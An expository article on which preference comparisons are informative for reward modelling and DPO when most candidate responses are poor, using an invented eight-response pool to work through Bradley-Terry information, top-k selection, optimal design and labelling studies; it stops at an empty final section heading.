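# Which preference comparisons are informative when most candidate responses are bad

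## Comparisons, reward models and candidate pools

Preference learning is a stage of language model training that uses comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. A label marks one response as better, and this is called the chosen response, while the other is the rejected response. Developers use preference learning for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. The usual reason for using comparisons, given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The choice of which pairs to compare matters most when the model's answers are mostly poor.

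Suppose a model has produced eight responses to one prompt, two good and six bad, and each response has a true quality, expressed as a number called its reward. The eight responses are the candidate pool. The good ones have rewards of 2.5 and 2.0, and the bad ones run from −2.0 down to −2.5 in steps of 0.1. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody observes true rewards. Eight responses make 28 possible pairs.

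| Kind of pair | Number | Difference in reward | Chance that a judge prefers the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good against good | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Good against bad | 12 | 4.0 to 5.0 | 98% to 99% |
| Bad against bad | 15 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 52% to 62% |

The last column follows from the Bradley-Terry model, explained below. More than half of the pairs compare two bad responses, and only one of the 28 compares the best response with the other good one. If the pool had only one good response, there would be 7 good-against-bad pairs, 21 bad-against-bad pairs and no good-against-good pairs. With six good responses and two bad ones, 15 pairs would compare good responses and one would compare bad ones. Comparisons between good responses are therefore scarce when the model is weak or the prompt is hard, and they become more common as the model improves.

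### How a comparison gets its label

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a set-up in which the model produces two responses to each prompt and human labellers say which they prefer. Labellers can also rank a larger set at once. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developers of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, collected rankings of four to nine responses per prompt and turned each ranking into all the pairs it implies. A ranking of the eight responses above would label all 28 pairs.

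Such pairs share a prompt, so their content overlaps heavily. InstructGPT's reward model overfit when these pairs were scattered through the dataset, so its developers kept the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their contributions. In the eight-response pool, that averaging would give the one pair of good responses 1/28 of the prompt's weight in training and the pairs of bad responses more than half.

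Human labels are expensive, and many developers now use a reward model, which gives each response a score, or an AI judge, a general language model with written instructions for judging. The *LLM-jp-4* developers, for example, had an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, score most responses for helpfulness in whole numbers from 1 to 10 (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). On a scale that coarse, the six bad responses in the example could easily tie. To handle ties, the developers draw one chosen response from those that share the top score and up to two rejected responses from those that share the bottom one. Liu and colleagues point out that using an AI judge replaces the probability that a person prefers A to B with the probability that the judge does, so any bias in the judge carries over to the model being trained.

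Labellers often record how strongly they prefer a response, but Lambert reports that the most common practice is to keep only which response they preferred. Meta's Llama 2 team included preference strength in the training formula, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements. Without preference strength, the pair 2.5 against −2.5 and the pair 2.5 against 2.0 look the same in the dataset, since each has one chosen response and one rejected response.

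### From labels to rewards

The Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, connects rewards with labels. The chance that a judge prefers response A to response B is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a difference of 0.5 gives 62% and a difference of 5.0 gives 99.3%. The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so lowering all eight rewards by 10 would leave every probability in the table unchanged. Comparisons within a pool can therefore show that two responses are about four points better than the others, but not that those two are good in an absolute sense.

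To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. Training then adjusts the model so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. For a pair with chosen response A and rejected response B, the quantity to minimize (the loss) is

−log σ(s(A) − s(B)),

where s is the model's score. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.47 when the chosen response leads by 0.5, and below 0.01 when it leads by 5. If only the last layer is free to change, Liu and colleagues show, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. A pair can then teach the model only about features on which its two responses differ.

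Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began with the goal that reinforcement learning from human feedback already had, which is to raise the expected reward while charging the model a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting away from a reference model. The reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage. Write π(A) for the probability that the trained model gives to response A, and π₀(A) for the reference model's. The best possible solution has a known form:

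π(A) = π₀(A) · e^(r(A)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(A) = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) + β log Z. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice, but Z is the same for both responses to a prompt and drops out of the difference that the Bradley-Terry model needs. What remains is a loss that depends only on the language model and its reference:

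−log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ).

The term β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) is the implicit reward of response A. It serves as the reward model's score, and it rises when training makes A more probable than it was under the reference. At the start of training the two models are identical, so all eight responses have an implicit reward of zero and all 28 pairs have the same loss. The change in probabilities needed to produce a given difference in implicit reward depends on β. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a common range of 0.03 to 0.1 for β. At 0.1, a difference of 0.5 means that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is about 150 times what it was under the reference. A difference of 5.0 requires that ratio to grow by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹.

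### What developers do with a pool

The simplest use of a candidate pool is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, classes this as a way of using more computation to answer, since it leaves the model's weights unchanged. On the eight-response pool, a perfect scorer would return the response worth 2.5. A scorer that picked the other good response would lose 0.5, and one that picked a bad response would lose at least 4.5. More samples raise the chance that the pool contains a strong response, but Liu and colleagues warn that they also make it easier to find a response that exploits the scorer's mistakes.

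Rejection sampling adds a training step. The developer samples many responses, scores them with a reward model, discards the poor ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Lambert says successful implementations use 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, and describes two ways of choosing which to keep. The developer can keep the top response to each prompt, even if all the responses to that prompt are bad, or keep the highest-scoring responses across all prompts, which may leave none for a hard prompt. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many papers say "rejection sampling" when they mean best-of-n, and that in statistics the term means an older procedure, which accepts each sample with a probability calculated so that the accepted samples follow a target distribution.

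For DPO the pool has to yield pairs, and the rule for drawing them largely settles which rows of the table the model ever sees:

- Best against worst takes the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* follows this rule with four responses per prompt. In the eight-response pool it always gives 2.5 against −2.5, the widest pair there is.
- Best against random keeps the best response as chosen and draws the rejected one from the remainder. Pan and colleagues describe it as an alternative that Khaki and colleagues tested in 2024. It would produce the good-against-good pair one time in seven.
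- Two at random would produce that pair one time in 28, and a bad-against-bad pair 15 times in 28.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) uses a finer scheme. It approximates the scores in a pool with a bell curve and picks seven responses: the highest, the lowest, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These give 21 kinds of pair, and the paper trains a separate model on each kind. A bell curve is a poor fit for a pool as lopsided as the one in the example. The mean there is about −1.1, but no response scores near that, and the seven points would land on only four responses, with three of the points on the response that scores −2.5.

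Some datasets don't draw both responses from a common pool. According to *DCRM* (2025), earlier DPO work often paired responses from two different people or two different models, so the chosen and rejected responses differed in authorship as well as quality.

### Quality gap, learned margin and certainty

The quality gap of a pair is the difference in true quality between its two responses. Researchers usually estimate it by the difference in an outside judge's scores. The learned margin is the difference between the scores that the model being trained currently gives the two responses, which under DPO are their implicit rewards. If the judge scores the responses 2.5 and −2.5, the quality gap stays at 5.0 throughout training, while the learned margin starts at zero and changes.

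Papers on data selection use "reward margin" for both the judged gap and the learned margin, so their advice can be contradictory. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that one group of studies selects pairs with a large judged gap, while another selects pairs with a small learned margin. A pair with large values for both would be chosen under the first rule and passed over under the second. *Less is More* (2025) compared the two measures across a preference dataset and found only a weak correlation. Some pairs had a high learned margin even though the outside scorer strongly favoured the rejected response. Learned margins from two models, with one and three billion parameters, agreed closely, so the mismatch is unlikely to be just noise in the learned margin.

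The certainty of a label depends on the labeller as well as on the reward gap. One extension of the Bradley-Terry model in the survey by Liu and colleagues multiplies the reward difference by a factor for the labeller's reliability. With a factor of 4, a labeller would prefer a response with reward 2.5 to one with reward 2.0 about 88% of the time. With a factor of 0.25, a labeller would pick the worse response more than 20% of the time even when the rewards were 2.5 and −2.5.

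Some methods estimate how certain a pair's label is from a model's own scores. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) does this, relying on an earlier finding that preference models' accuracy rises with their predicted margin roughly along the logistic curve. This relationship holds on average but can fail badly on a single pair. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model in training favoured the correct one by 5.5. A reward model used as a labeller also gives a pair the same label every time, so its labels look certain whether or not they are right. A large score difference from one reward model therefore does not by itself make a pair wide-gap. In a wide-gap pair, one response is so clearly better that almost any judge would give the same label. A close pair has a small quality gap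 and an uncertain label.

### Two suspicions about wide-gap pairs

All twelve good-against-bad pairs in the example are wide-gap pairs, which are criticized for two reasons. The first is that they waste labels, since paying somebody to confirm an outcome that was already 98% certain adds little information. Liu and colleagues make the same point using Fisher information, a measure of how much an observation narrows the estimate of an unknown quantity. The second is that they inflate margins by teaching the model to score responses further and further apart without making it any better at telling good from best. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives this some theoretical support. It derives that margins in the reward learned from such data grow linearly with n, although it counts this as a benefit because wider margins are easier to learn. In practice, according to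 *Differential Information Distribution* (2025), some methods maximize the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses and others look for minimal differences.

Part of the disagreement is over what "informative" means. A pair can be informative for estimating rewards across the whole pool, and wide gaps have some advantage for that purpose. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compared learning from original scores with learning from evenly spaced scores that kept the same order. Even spacing led to more accurate orderings, especially among the responses whose original scores were closest, but the advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

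When the goal is to pick the single best response, as in best-of-n, and we already know which two responses are good, only the comparison between those two can change the choice. The 15 comparisons between bad responses don't help, however uncertain their labels are.

Improving a model is a different goal from either, and for this goal the quality of the two responses matters as well as the gap between them. Pan and colleagues build their experiments around this distinction. A pair with quality scores of 2.5 and 2.0 has the same gap as a pair with scores of −2.0 and −2.5, so their labels are equally uncertain under the Bradley-Terry model. But DPO on the first pair raises a good response relative to another good one, while DPO on the second rewards the model for a bad response because the other was slightly worse.

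## How much a single comparison can reveal

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information that a label gives about a pair's reward gap depends only on the size of that gap. To calculate it, write d for the reward difference between responses A and B, and p = σ(d) for the chance that a judge prefers A. Let y be 1 if the judge picks A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

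The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to d simplifies to y − p, the difference between the label and its expected value. Fisher information is the variance of that derivative, which for a yes-or-no outcome is

I(d) = p(1 − p).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a single comparison provides p(1 − p) of Fisher information about the reward gap between two responses, where p is the probability that the first is preferred. This information peaks at 0.25 when the two rewards are equal and shrinks towards zero as the winner becomes predictable. With m independent labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(m · p(1 − p)). Reducing that error to 0.5 takes about 17 labels if the true gap is 0.5 and about 226 if it is 4.

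Entropy, a related measure, is the average surprise in the label: −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit.

| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | Fisher information about the gap | Entropy of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.249 | 0.998 bits |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.235 | 0.956 bits |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.076 | 0.413 bits |
| 4.0 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.130 bits |
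| 5.0 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.058 bits |

Both measures rank pairs in the same order, but Fisher information falls faster as the gap widens. When the gap grows from 0.5 to 4, Fisher information falls to about a thirteenth of its original value and entropy to about a seventh. These drops are why people complain that wide-gap pairs waste labels.

### Uncertain pairs that don't affect the choice

If labellers judge each of the 28 pairs in the eight-response pool once, the 15 bad-against-bad pairs supply 91% of the summed p(1 − p), the 12 good-against-bad pairs 3%, and the one good-against-good pair 6%. Measured this way, most of the information comes from pairs that can't change which response is best.

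Choosing pairs by uncertainty makes the problem worse. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares eight ways of choosing pairs for labelling. One of them, entropy sampling, picks the pairs for which the current reward model's prediction is closest to 50%. With accurate predictions on our pool, it would pick 14 bad-against-bad pairs before the good-against-good pair, which ties for fifteenth place with the pair −2.0 against −2.5. This happens because p(1 − p) doesn't account for whether a gap matters to the final choice.

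A label can be unpredictable because the judge is inconsistent or because the developer doesn't yet know which response is better. Suppose the developer knows that two responses are 4 points apart but has no idea which is ahead. The developer has only a 50% chance of predicting the first label, yet that label removes on average 0.87 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about which response is better. If the responses are only 0.5 points apart, the first label is just as unpredictable but removes only 0.04 bits on average. BatchBALD, another method in the comparison by Shen and colleagues, accounts for this difference by choosing pairs whose labels would reduce uncertainty about the reward model itself. A label on a pair with a wide gap is therefore wasted only if the developer could already have predicted the winner. In a pool of obviously bad responses, an automatic scorer that needs little compute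 can often make that prediction.

### Finding the best response, or the best few

Statisticians have a separate theory for picking winners, called top-k identification, which aims to find the k best of n items with as few noisy comparisons as possible. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies a version in which the experimenter picks each pair based on earlier results and stops once the chance of returning a wrong set is at most δ. A wrong set has to reverse at least one boundary pair, meaning a pair with one item inside the true top k and one outside it. There are k(n − k) of these pairs. For the single best of our eight responses, there are seven boundary pairs, six of which have wide gaps.

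Those six are cheap to settle. With only two responses to order, the bound that Goldberger and Rudi use says that for small δ the expected number of labels is at least about

log(1/δ) / (log 2 − H),

where H is the entropy of the label in natural-log units. At an error rate of 1%, this comes to about 150 labels for a gap of 0.5 and about 8 for a gap of 4. A wide gap is hard to measure but easy to detect, because the judge almost always picks the same side.

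*The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2020) presents SEEKS, a method that needs a number of comparisons that grows with the sum of 1/Δ² over all the items, apart from logarithmic factors. Here Δ = |p − ½|, where p is the probability that an item beats one at the boundary, the k-th or (k+1)-th best. For our pool with k = 1, each good response adds about 67 to the sum and each bad one about 4, for a total of 158. With k = 2, the boundary falls in the wide gap between 2.0 and −2.0, and the total drops to 34. Most of the comparisons needed to find the best response are therefore spent separating it from the runner-up.

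SEEKS works by repeated screening. It picks a pivot, an item close to the current k-th best, and compares the others with it. It accepts items clearly above the pivot, drops items clearly below it, and uses its remaining comparisons on the ones in between. For a mostly bad pool, this suggests using a few labels to discard the bad responses and many more to compare the good ones.

The gap at the boundary also matters when the experimenter can't use earlier results to choose later comparisons. *Spectral MLE* (Chen and Suh, 2015) assumes Bradley-Terry labels on randomly chosen pairs and finds that the separation between the K-th and (K+1)-th items determines whether anyone can identify the top K. *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking* (2017) extends the problem to labellers who pick a favourite from a set of up to l items. The number of comparisons needed to place item i below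 item k then grows as θₖ²/(θₖ − θᵢ)², where θ is the exponential of the reward. For the best response in our pool, this ratio is 6.5 against the runner-up and about 1 against any of the bad responses. The size of the set affects only a term n/l, the number of comparisons needed to see every item at least once. Using larger sets therefore speeds up the screening but does little to help distinguish the top two responses.

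These guarantees have conditions. Ren and colleagues' upper bound covers a broad class of models that includes Bradley-Terry, but Goldberger and Rudi note that the matching lower bound assumes Gaussian noise and rewards between 0 and 1. Our pool spans a wider range, 5 points. Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm matches the theoretical minimum exactly, but only as δ approaches zero. In their simulations at δ = 0.01, its stopping rule sometimes stopped so late that older methods finished sooner. All of this work also assumes that repeating a comparison gives a fresh, independent label. Having a different person judge each time approximately meets this assumption, but a reward model can't meet it.

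### When responses share features

So far every response has had its own unknown reward, and a label on one pair has revealed nothing about other prompts. Reward models are useful because they generalize, and the simplest model of generalization makes the reward a weighted sum of a response's features. For one comparison, Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information about the weights as

p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ,

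where Δφ is the list of differences between the two responses' features. With a single feature, this is p(1 − p) times the squared feature difference.

That square changes which pair is best. Let the reward be βx, where x is the feature and β its unknown weight, and let the two responses differ by Δx. The gap is d = βΔx, so the information about β is

p(1 − p) · Δx² = p(1 − p) · d² / β².

If the developer can choose any gap, the best choice maximizes d² p(1 − p). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

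2/d + 1 − 2p = 0, or d(2p − 1) = 2.

The positive solution is d ≈ 2.40, where p ≈ 0.917, so the most informative comparison is one that the better response wins about 92% of the time. The table gives the number of labels needed to reduce the standard error of β to half of β's true value. These numbers are large-sample approximations, so the smaller ones are rough.

| Reward gap | Information about β, as a share of the maximum | Labels needed |
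|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 68 |
| 1.0 | 45% | 20 |
| 2.4 | 100% | 9 |
| 4.0 | 64% | 14 |
| 5.0 | 38% | 24 |

A gap of 4 now gives almost five times as much information as a gap of 0.5, whereas before it gave a thirteenth as much. When two responses have nearly the same feature value, each is about equally likely to be preferred whatever the weight is, so the label barely helps to estimate the weight. A larger difference in the feature makes the weight's effect easier to see, until the outcome becomes so predictable that further labels add little.

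Transport researchers had reached the same number by 1998. In *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues studied surveys that ask people to choose between hypothetical journeys, such as a cheap slow one and an expensive fast one. They minimized the variance of an estimated weight in a two-option logit model, which has the same form as Bradley-Terry. The best utility difference was ±2.399, which gives choice probabilities of 0.917 and 0.083. Researchers in the field commonly looked for marginal choices instead, believing these carried the most information. Toner and colleagues tried their design on motorists' parking choices and report that it outperformed a standard one.

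They also note that the designer needs a good guess at the weights before collecting any data in order to set the gap at 2.4, and that when there are several weights, only one at a time can reach the maximum precision. According to the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), statisticians have characterized the best design for two factors under the Bradley-Terry model, but general results for more complex cases seem difficult to obtain.

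The 92% result does not always favor wide-gap pairs, as an example with two features shows. Suppose that reward is coherence plus insight, each with a true weight of 1. Two good responses are equally coherent and differ by 0.5 in insight. A good response and a bad one differ by 3.5 in coherence and 0.5 in insight, for a total gap of 4. Two bad responses differ by 0.5 in coherence and not at all in insight. Even if we already know the weight on coherence, the good-bad pair gives a thirteenth as much information about insight as the good-good pair, and the bad-bad pair gives none. The ideal pair for learning about insight would match on coherence and differ by 2.4 in insight, but a weak model may never produce such a pair.

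With many features, the designer needs a way to combine the information about all the weights. D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of the total information matrix, which shrinks the joint confidence region for the weights. Some designs leave out the factor p(1 − p) and use only feature differences, so with one feature they would always pick the widest gap. Leaving out the factor amounts to approximating the preference model by a straight line, and *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that such designs are not guaranteed to be optimal.

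Shen and colleagues tested D-optimal selection on reward models, treating the inputs to the last layer as the features. They used responses from three language models with two to eight billion parameters, prompts from two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, and existing reward models in place of human labellers. In each round, they selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates and retrained the reward model. D-optimal selection gave the best and most stable results, both for ranking 500 responses to a test prompt and for picking the best of them. It beat entropy sampling and a rule that chose the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. This fits the theory, under which the best pairs have varied features and moderate gaps. But D-optimality rewards accurate estimates of every weight, including weights that don't affect which response is best, and other researchers have based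 the design criterion on the final policy instead.

Even an efficient design may need some wide-gap pairs. In *The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019) return to the case where each item has its own reward and prove that whenever a D-optimal design uses the smallest possible number of distinct pairs, those pairs link the items in a chain. Our pool would need seven pairs. For a chain, the determinant is proportional to the product of the pairs' p(1 − p) values, so the best chain links the responses in order of reward. Six of its pairs are close and one, 2.0 against −2.0, is wide. Without the wide pair, the labels would contain no information about how far apart the good and bad groups are, or even which group is better.

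### Why the reward range can enter exponentially

Developers often compare a model's new responses with responses from an older, weaker model. Suppose labellers compare each of our two good responses only with the response worth −2.5. The better one wins 99.3% of the time and the other 98.9%. Separating those win rates by two standard errors takes about 7,600 labels in total, while comparing the two good responses directly takes about 63 labels for the same two-standard-error separation. If the weak response were worth 5 points less, the indirect comparison would take about 1.1 million labels. Each extra point between the good responses and the weak one multiplies the number of labels by roughly e, or 2.7.

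In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace a weakness in earlier theory to this effect. They study online training, in which a model produces responses, receives labels on them and updates before producing more. Earlier proofs bounded the error in predicted win probabilities, then divided by the slope of the logistic function to bound the error in reward. That slope is p(1 − p), the Fisher information from the start of this section. Dividing by it multiplies the error by 4 when the rewards are equal, by 57 at a gap of 4 and by 150 at a gap of 5. In the worst case the gap equals the whole range of rewards, R_max, so the bound on the number of samples grows exponentially with R_max.

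Chen and colleagues argue that the problem is real, not just a product of loose proofs. Some online methods draw one response from the current model and the other from the fixed model that training started with. As the current model improves, it wins nearly every comparison, even with responses that are far from the best it could give. Best-of-n selection can make the problem worse because the gap between chosen and rejected responses widens as n grows.

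The proposed remedy, an algorithm called SE-POPO, keeps the opponent close to the model being trained. The opponent stays fixed within each stage of training, and the policy from one stage becomes the opponent for the next. The training loss includes a bonus for policies that might have a high win rate against the current opponent, whereas earlier methods gave the bonus to policies that might have a high reward.

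The proof depends on a lemma about nearby opponents. If a response is at most 1 point better than its opponent, then the gap between its reward and the best response's is at most 20 · R_max times the gap between their win rates against that opponent, where R_max is the reward range. The starting model may be much too weak an opponent for the lemma to apply, but each stage still improves on its opponent by at least a constant amount. This is because the best response would beat such a weak opponent almost every time, and a policy with nearly the same win rate must be clearly better than the opponent too. About R_max stages are therefore enough to produce an opponent with close to the best reward.

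The resulting sample bound is proportional to R_max⁷/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward, with further factors for the number of features and the size of the set of candidate reward functions. It assumes Bradley-Terry labels, rewards within a known range, and a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. Preference probabilities must also be linear in known features, and the best policy can't be too far from the starting model. The seventh power is a serious limitation for small ranges. When R_max is 5, R_max⁷ is 78,125 while e^(R_max) is only 148, and the exponential doesn't overtake the seventh power until R_max is about 21. The theorem therefore shows that exponential growth is avoidable, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how many labels a pool like ours needs.

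Chen and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using labels from a reward model. SE-POPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1% for iterative DPO. This benchmark compares a model's answers with a reference model's and corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The difference may not be due only to the choice of opponent, because SE-POPO also adds the exploration bonus.

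A separate test isolated the effect of where the responses come from by running iterative DPO in two versions. One drew both responses from the current model, and the other drew one of them from the initial model. After the second round, the two versions had almost the same win rate against the initial model, 87.0% and 86.8%, but the version that drew both responses from the current model had a higher average reward, −3.35 against −4.09. In the third round, that version's rewards continued to shift noticeably, while the other's hardly moved.

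## What labelling studies show about close and wide-gap pairs

When a labeller says that one response is much better than another, other labellers are more likely to agree. HelpSteer3 is a public dataset of response comparisons whose annotators recorded which response they preferred and how strongly, from 1 to 3. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, used it to test how well strength predicts agreement. They set aside one annotator's judgment of a pair and kept the case only if all the other annotators preferred the same response. They then averaged the strength those others had reported and checked whether the remaining annotator agreed.

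| Average strength reported by the others | Judgments set aside | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The weakest and strongest groups differ by 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.0 to 4.3. A larger part of the dataset, with 57,566 judgments, gave a similar difference of 4.2 points.

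These figures overstate how often annotators agree. When three annotators split two to one, the dissenter's judgment counts as one disagreement, but the other two judgments drop out of the count because setting aside either one leaves two annotators who disagree. When all three agree, they contribute three agreements. The audit therefore supports the claim that weak preferences are less reproducible, but its 96% is not a general rate of agreement on close pairs.

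People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". An answer of "about the same" on the second visit counted as a change.

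The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance, and the judgments are not independent because they come from only ten people. The difference is in the same direction as the HelpSteer3 result, however. More surprisingly, a quarter of the "much better" judgments did not hold three days later, although a language model had screened the pairs for substantial differences in content. A strong stated preference is therefore not enough to make a pair wide-gap.

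The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, whose labels were more reliable. This left 291 of the 673 judgments in which participants had preferred one side, so they discarded more than half of the data.

### Noisy labels and biased labels

Under the Bradley-Terry model, close pairs are the most informative about the reward gap, but they are also the pairs where labels favour the worse response most often. The information formula already accounts for such labels, because the size of the gap is estimated from their percentage. But estimating a percentage takes many labels, either on the same pair or on other pairs with similar features. In the HelpSteer2 training data that Khorasani and colleagues used, 6,764 of 6,765 prompts had only one distinct pair of responses, so no other comparison on the same prompt could correct a wrong label.

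Labelling errors that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for change how informative close pairs are relative to wide-gap pairs, and which kind of pair they favour depends on the kind of error. If labellers press the wrong button 10% of the time on every pair, a label carries 37% less information about the gap when the gap is 0.5, and 89% less when it is 4. Wide-gap pairs lose more because the size of a wide gap is estimated from the rare cases where a labeller really does prefer the worse response, and those are hard to tell apart from slips.

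A bias shared by all labellers distorts close pairs more than wide-gap pairs. Suppose every labeller treats the longer response as one point better than it is. If the shorter response is actually better by 0.5, labellers will choose the longer one 62% of the time, and collecting more labels will only make the wrong answer look more certain. If the shorter response is better by 4, labellers will still choose the shorter one 95% of the time. Whether a close pair is worth labelling therefore depends on what besides quality could influence labellers' choices.

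### What response times add

A labeller who chooses quickly usually has a clear preference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use response times to get more information from easy choices. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for either option builds up as a random walk with a steady drift. The drift, u, is proportional to the difference in value between the options, and the labeller decides when the evidence reaches a barrier at distance a on either side.

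In this model the chance of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−2au)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward gap of 2au. The average decision time is (a/u) · tanh(au), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. If we score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then

average choice / average decision time = u/a.

The ratio stays proportional to the difference in value even when the choice is almost certain. When the gap grows from 4 to 5, the better response's chance of winning rises by only one percentage point, but the average decision time falls by 18%. For close pairs, when the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of winning rises by ten points, but the average decision time falls by only 2%.

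Response times could therefore provide some of the information that win rates miss in wide-gap pairs. If labellers follow the drift-diffusion model exactly, it takes about 680 labels to distinguish the two good responses in the eight-response pool by how long labellers take to compare each with the worst one, instead of the 7,600 that win rates require. Comparing the two good responses directly still takes far fewer labels, about 63.

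Li and colleagues tested their estimator on finding the best item with a fixed budget. In simulations based on three existing datasets of human choices between simple options such as snacks, adding response times led to faster learning than using choices alone. But when a labeller compares two long answers, most of the recorded time is reading time, which the method would have to subtract before it could infer preference from the rest.

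### Choosing pairs for the final policy

Most developers have only annotators' choices to work with, and a limited budget for collecting them. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes sampling a larger candidate pool than usual and labelling only a few pairs from it, because generating responses is cheap and human labels are expensive. The developer picks all the pairs before seeing any labels, which suits companies that send comparisons to annotators in large batches.

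The plan for choosing pairs is a design, D, which gives each possible pair a probability of selection. Han and colleagues judge a design by how good the model is after DPO, measured by its expected reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. Their criterion combines two matrices:

- Σ_D describes what the labels can reveal. For each pair, take the gradient g of the difference in implicit reward with respect to the model's parameters θ, which shows how each parameter affects the comparison. Σ_D is the average of ggᵀ over the pairs that the design selects.
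- I describes which parameters matter. For each response, take the gradient s of its log-probability. I is the average of ssᵀ over responses from the best achievable policy. It is large in directions where a small change in the parameters would noticeably change what the model says.

The criterion is

tr(I Σ_D†),

where † marks a pseudoinverse (an inverse that leaves out directions no comparison can reveal) and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. Inverting Σ_D turns information into remaining uncertainty, and multiplying by I weights that uncertainty by its effect on the model's output. A good design makes the trace small by spending labels where an error would change the policy most.

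Han and colleagues prove that, for large enough n, a DPO model trained on n labels has a shortfall of at most a constant times tr(I Σ_D†)/n, with high probability. They also prove that no method of learning from the same comparisons can have a shortfall below (β/2n) · tr(I Σ_D†) when averaged over a range of possible true parameters. Since the trace appears in both bounds, it determines how good a design can be, up to constant factors. The proofs assume that the policy class contains the best policy and that the selected pairs cover every direction the parameters can move in.

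The eight-response pool shows what the criterion favours. Suppose each response has its own parameter, the reference model is equally likely to produce all eight, and β is 1. The best policy then gives the response worth 2.5 a probability of 60%, the one worth 2.0 a probability of 37%, and the six bad ones 3% between them. To keep the calculation simple, consider only designs that compare the top response with each of the others. The trace is then proportional to the sum of

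πⱼ(1 − πⱼ) / wⱼ

over the other seven responses, where πⱼ is a response's probability under the best policy and wⱼ is its share of the labels. The best shares are proportional to √(πⱼ(1 − πⱼ)). About 53% of the labels go to the comparison between the two good responses, compared with 14% under an equal split. This design spends most of its labels at the frontier, and it does so because errors there affect what the model will say.

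This calculation uses the true rewards, which the developer doesn't know. Han and colleagues replace the best policy with the reference model and prove that this loses little if the two have similar parameters. In the example, the two models' parameters are not similar. The reference model treats all eight responses alike, so the substitute design does too, and it gives the good-against-good comparison 14% of the labels.

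Like the simpler designs that use only feature differences, the criterion leaves out p(1 − p), so it does not avoid pairs with an obvious winner. Han and colleagues bound this factor by constants, which is valid when rewards have a limited range, but those constants can be large. The practical method therefore selects for variety in the responses' features and for relevance to what the model already tends to generate, but does not favour close pairs or good responses.

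### Tests of the trace criterion

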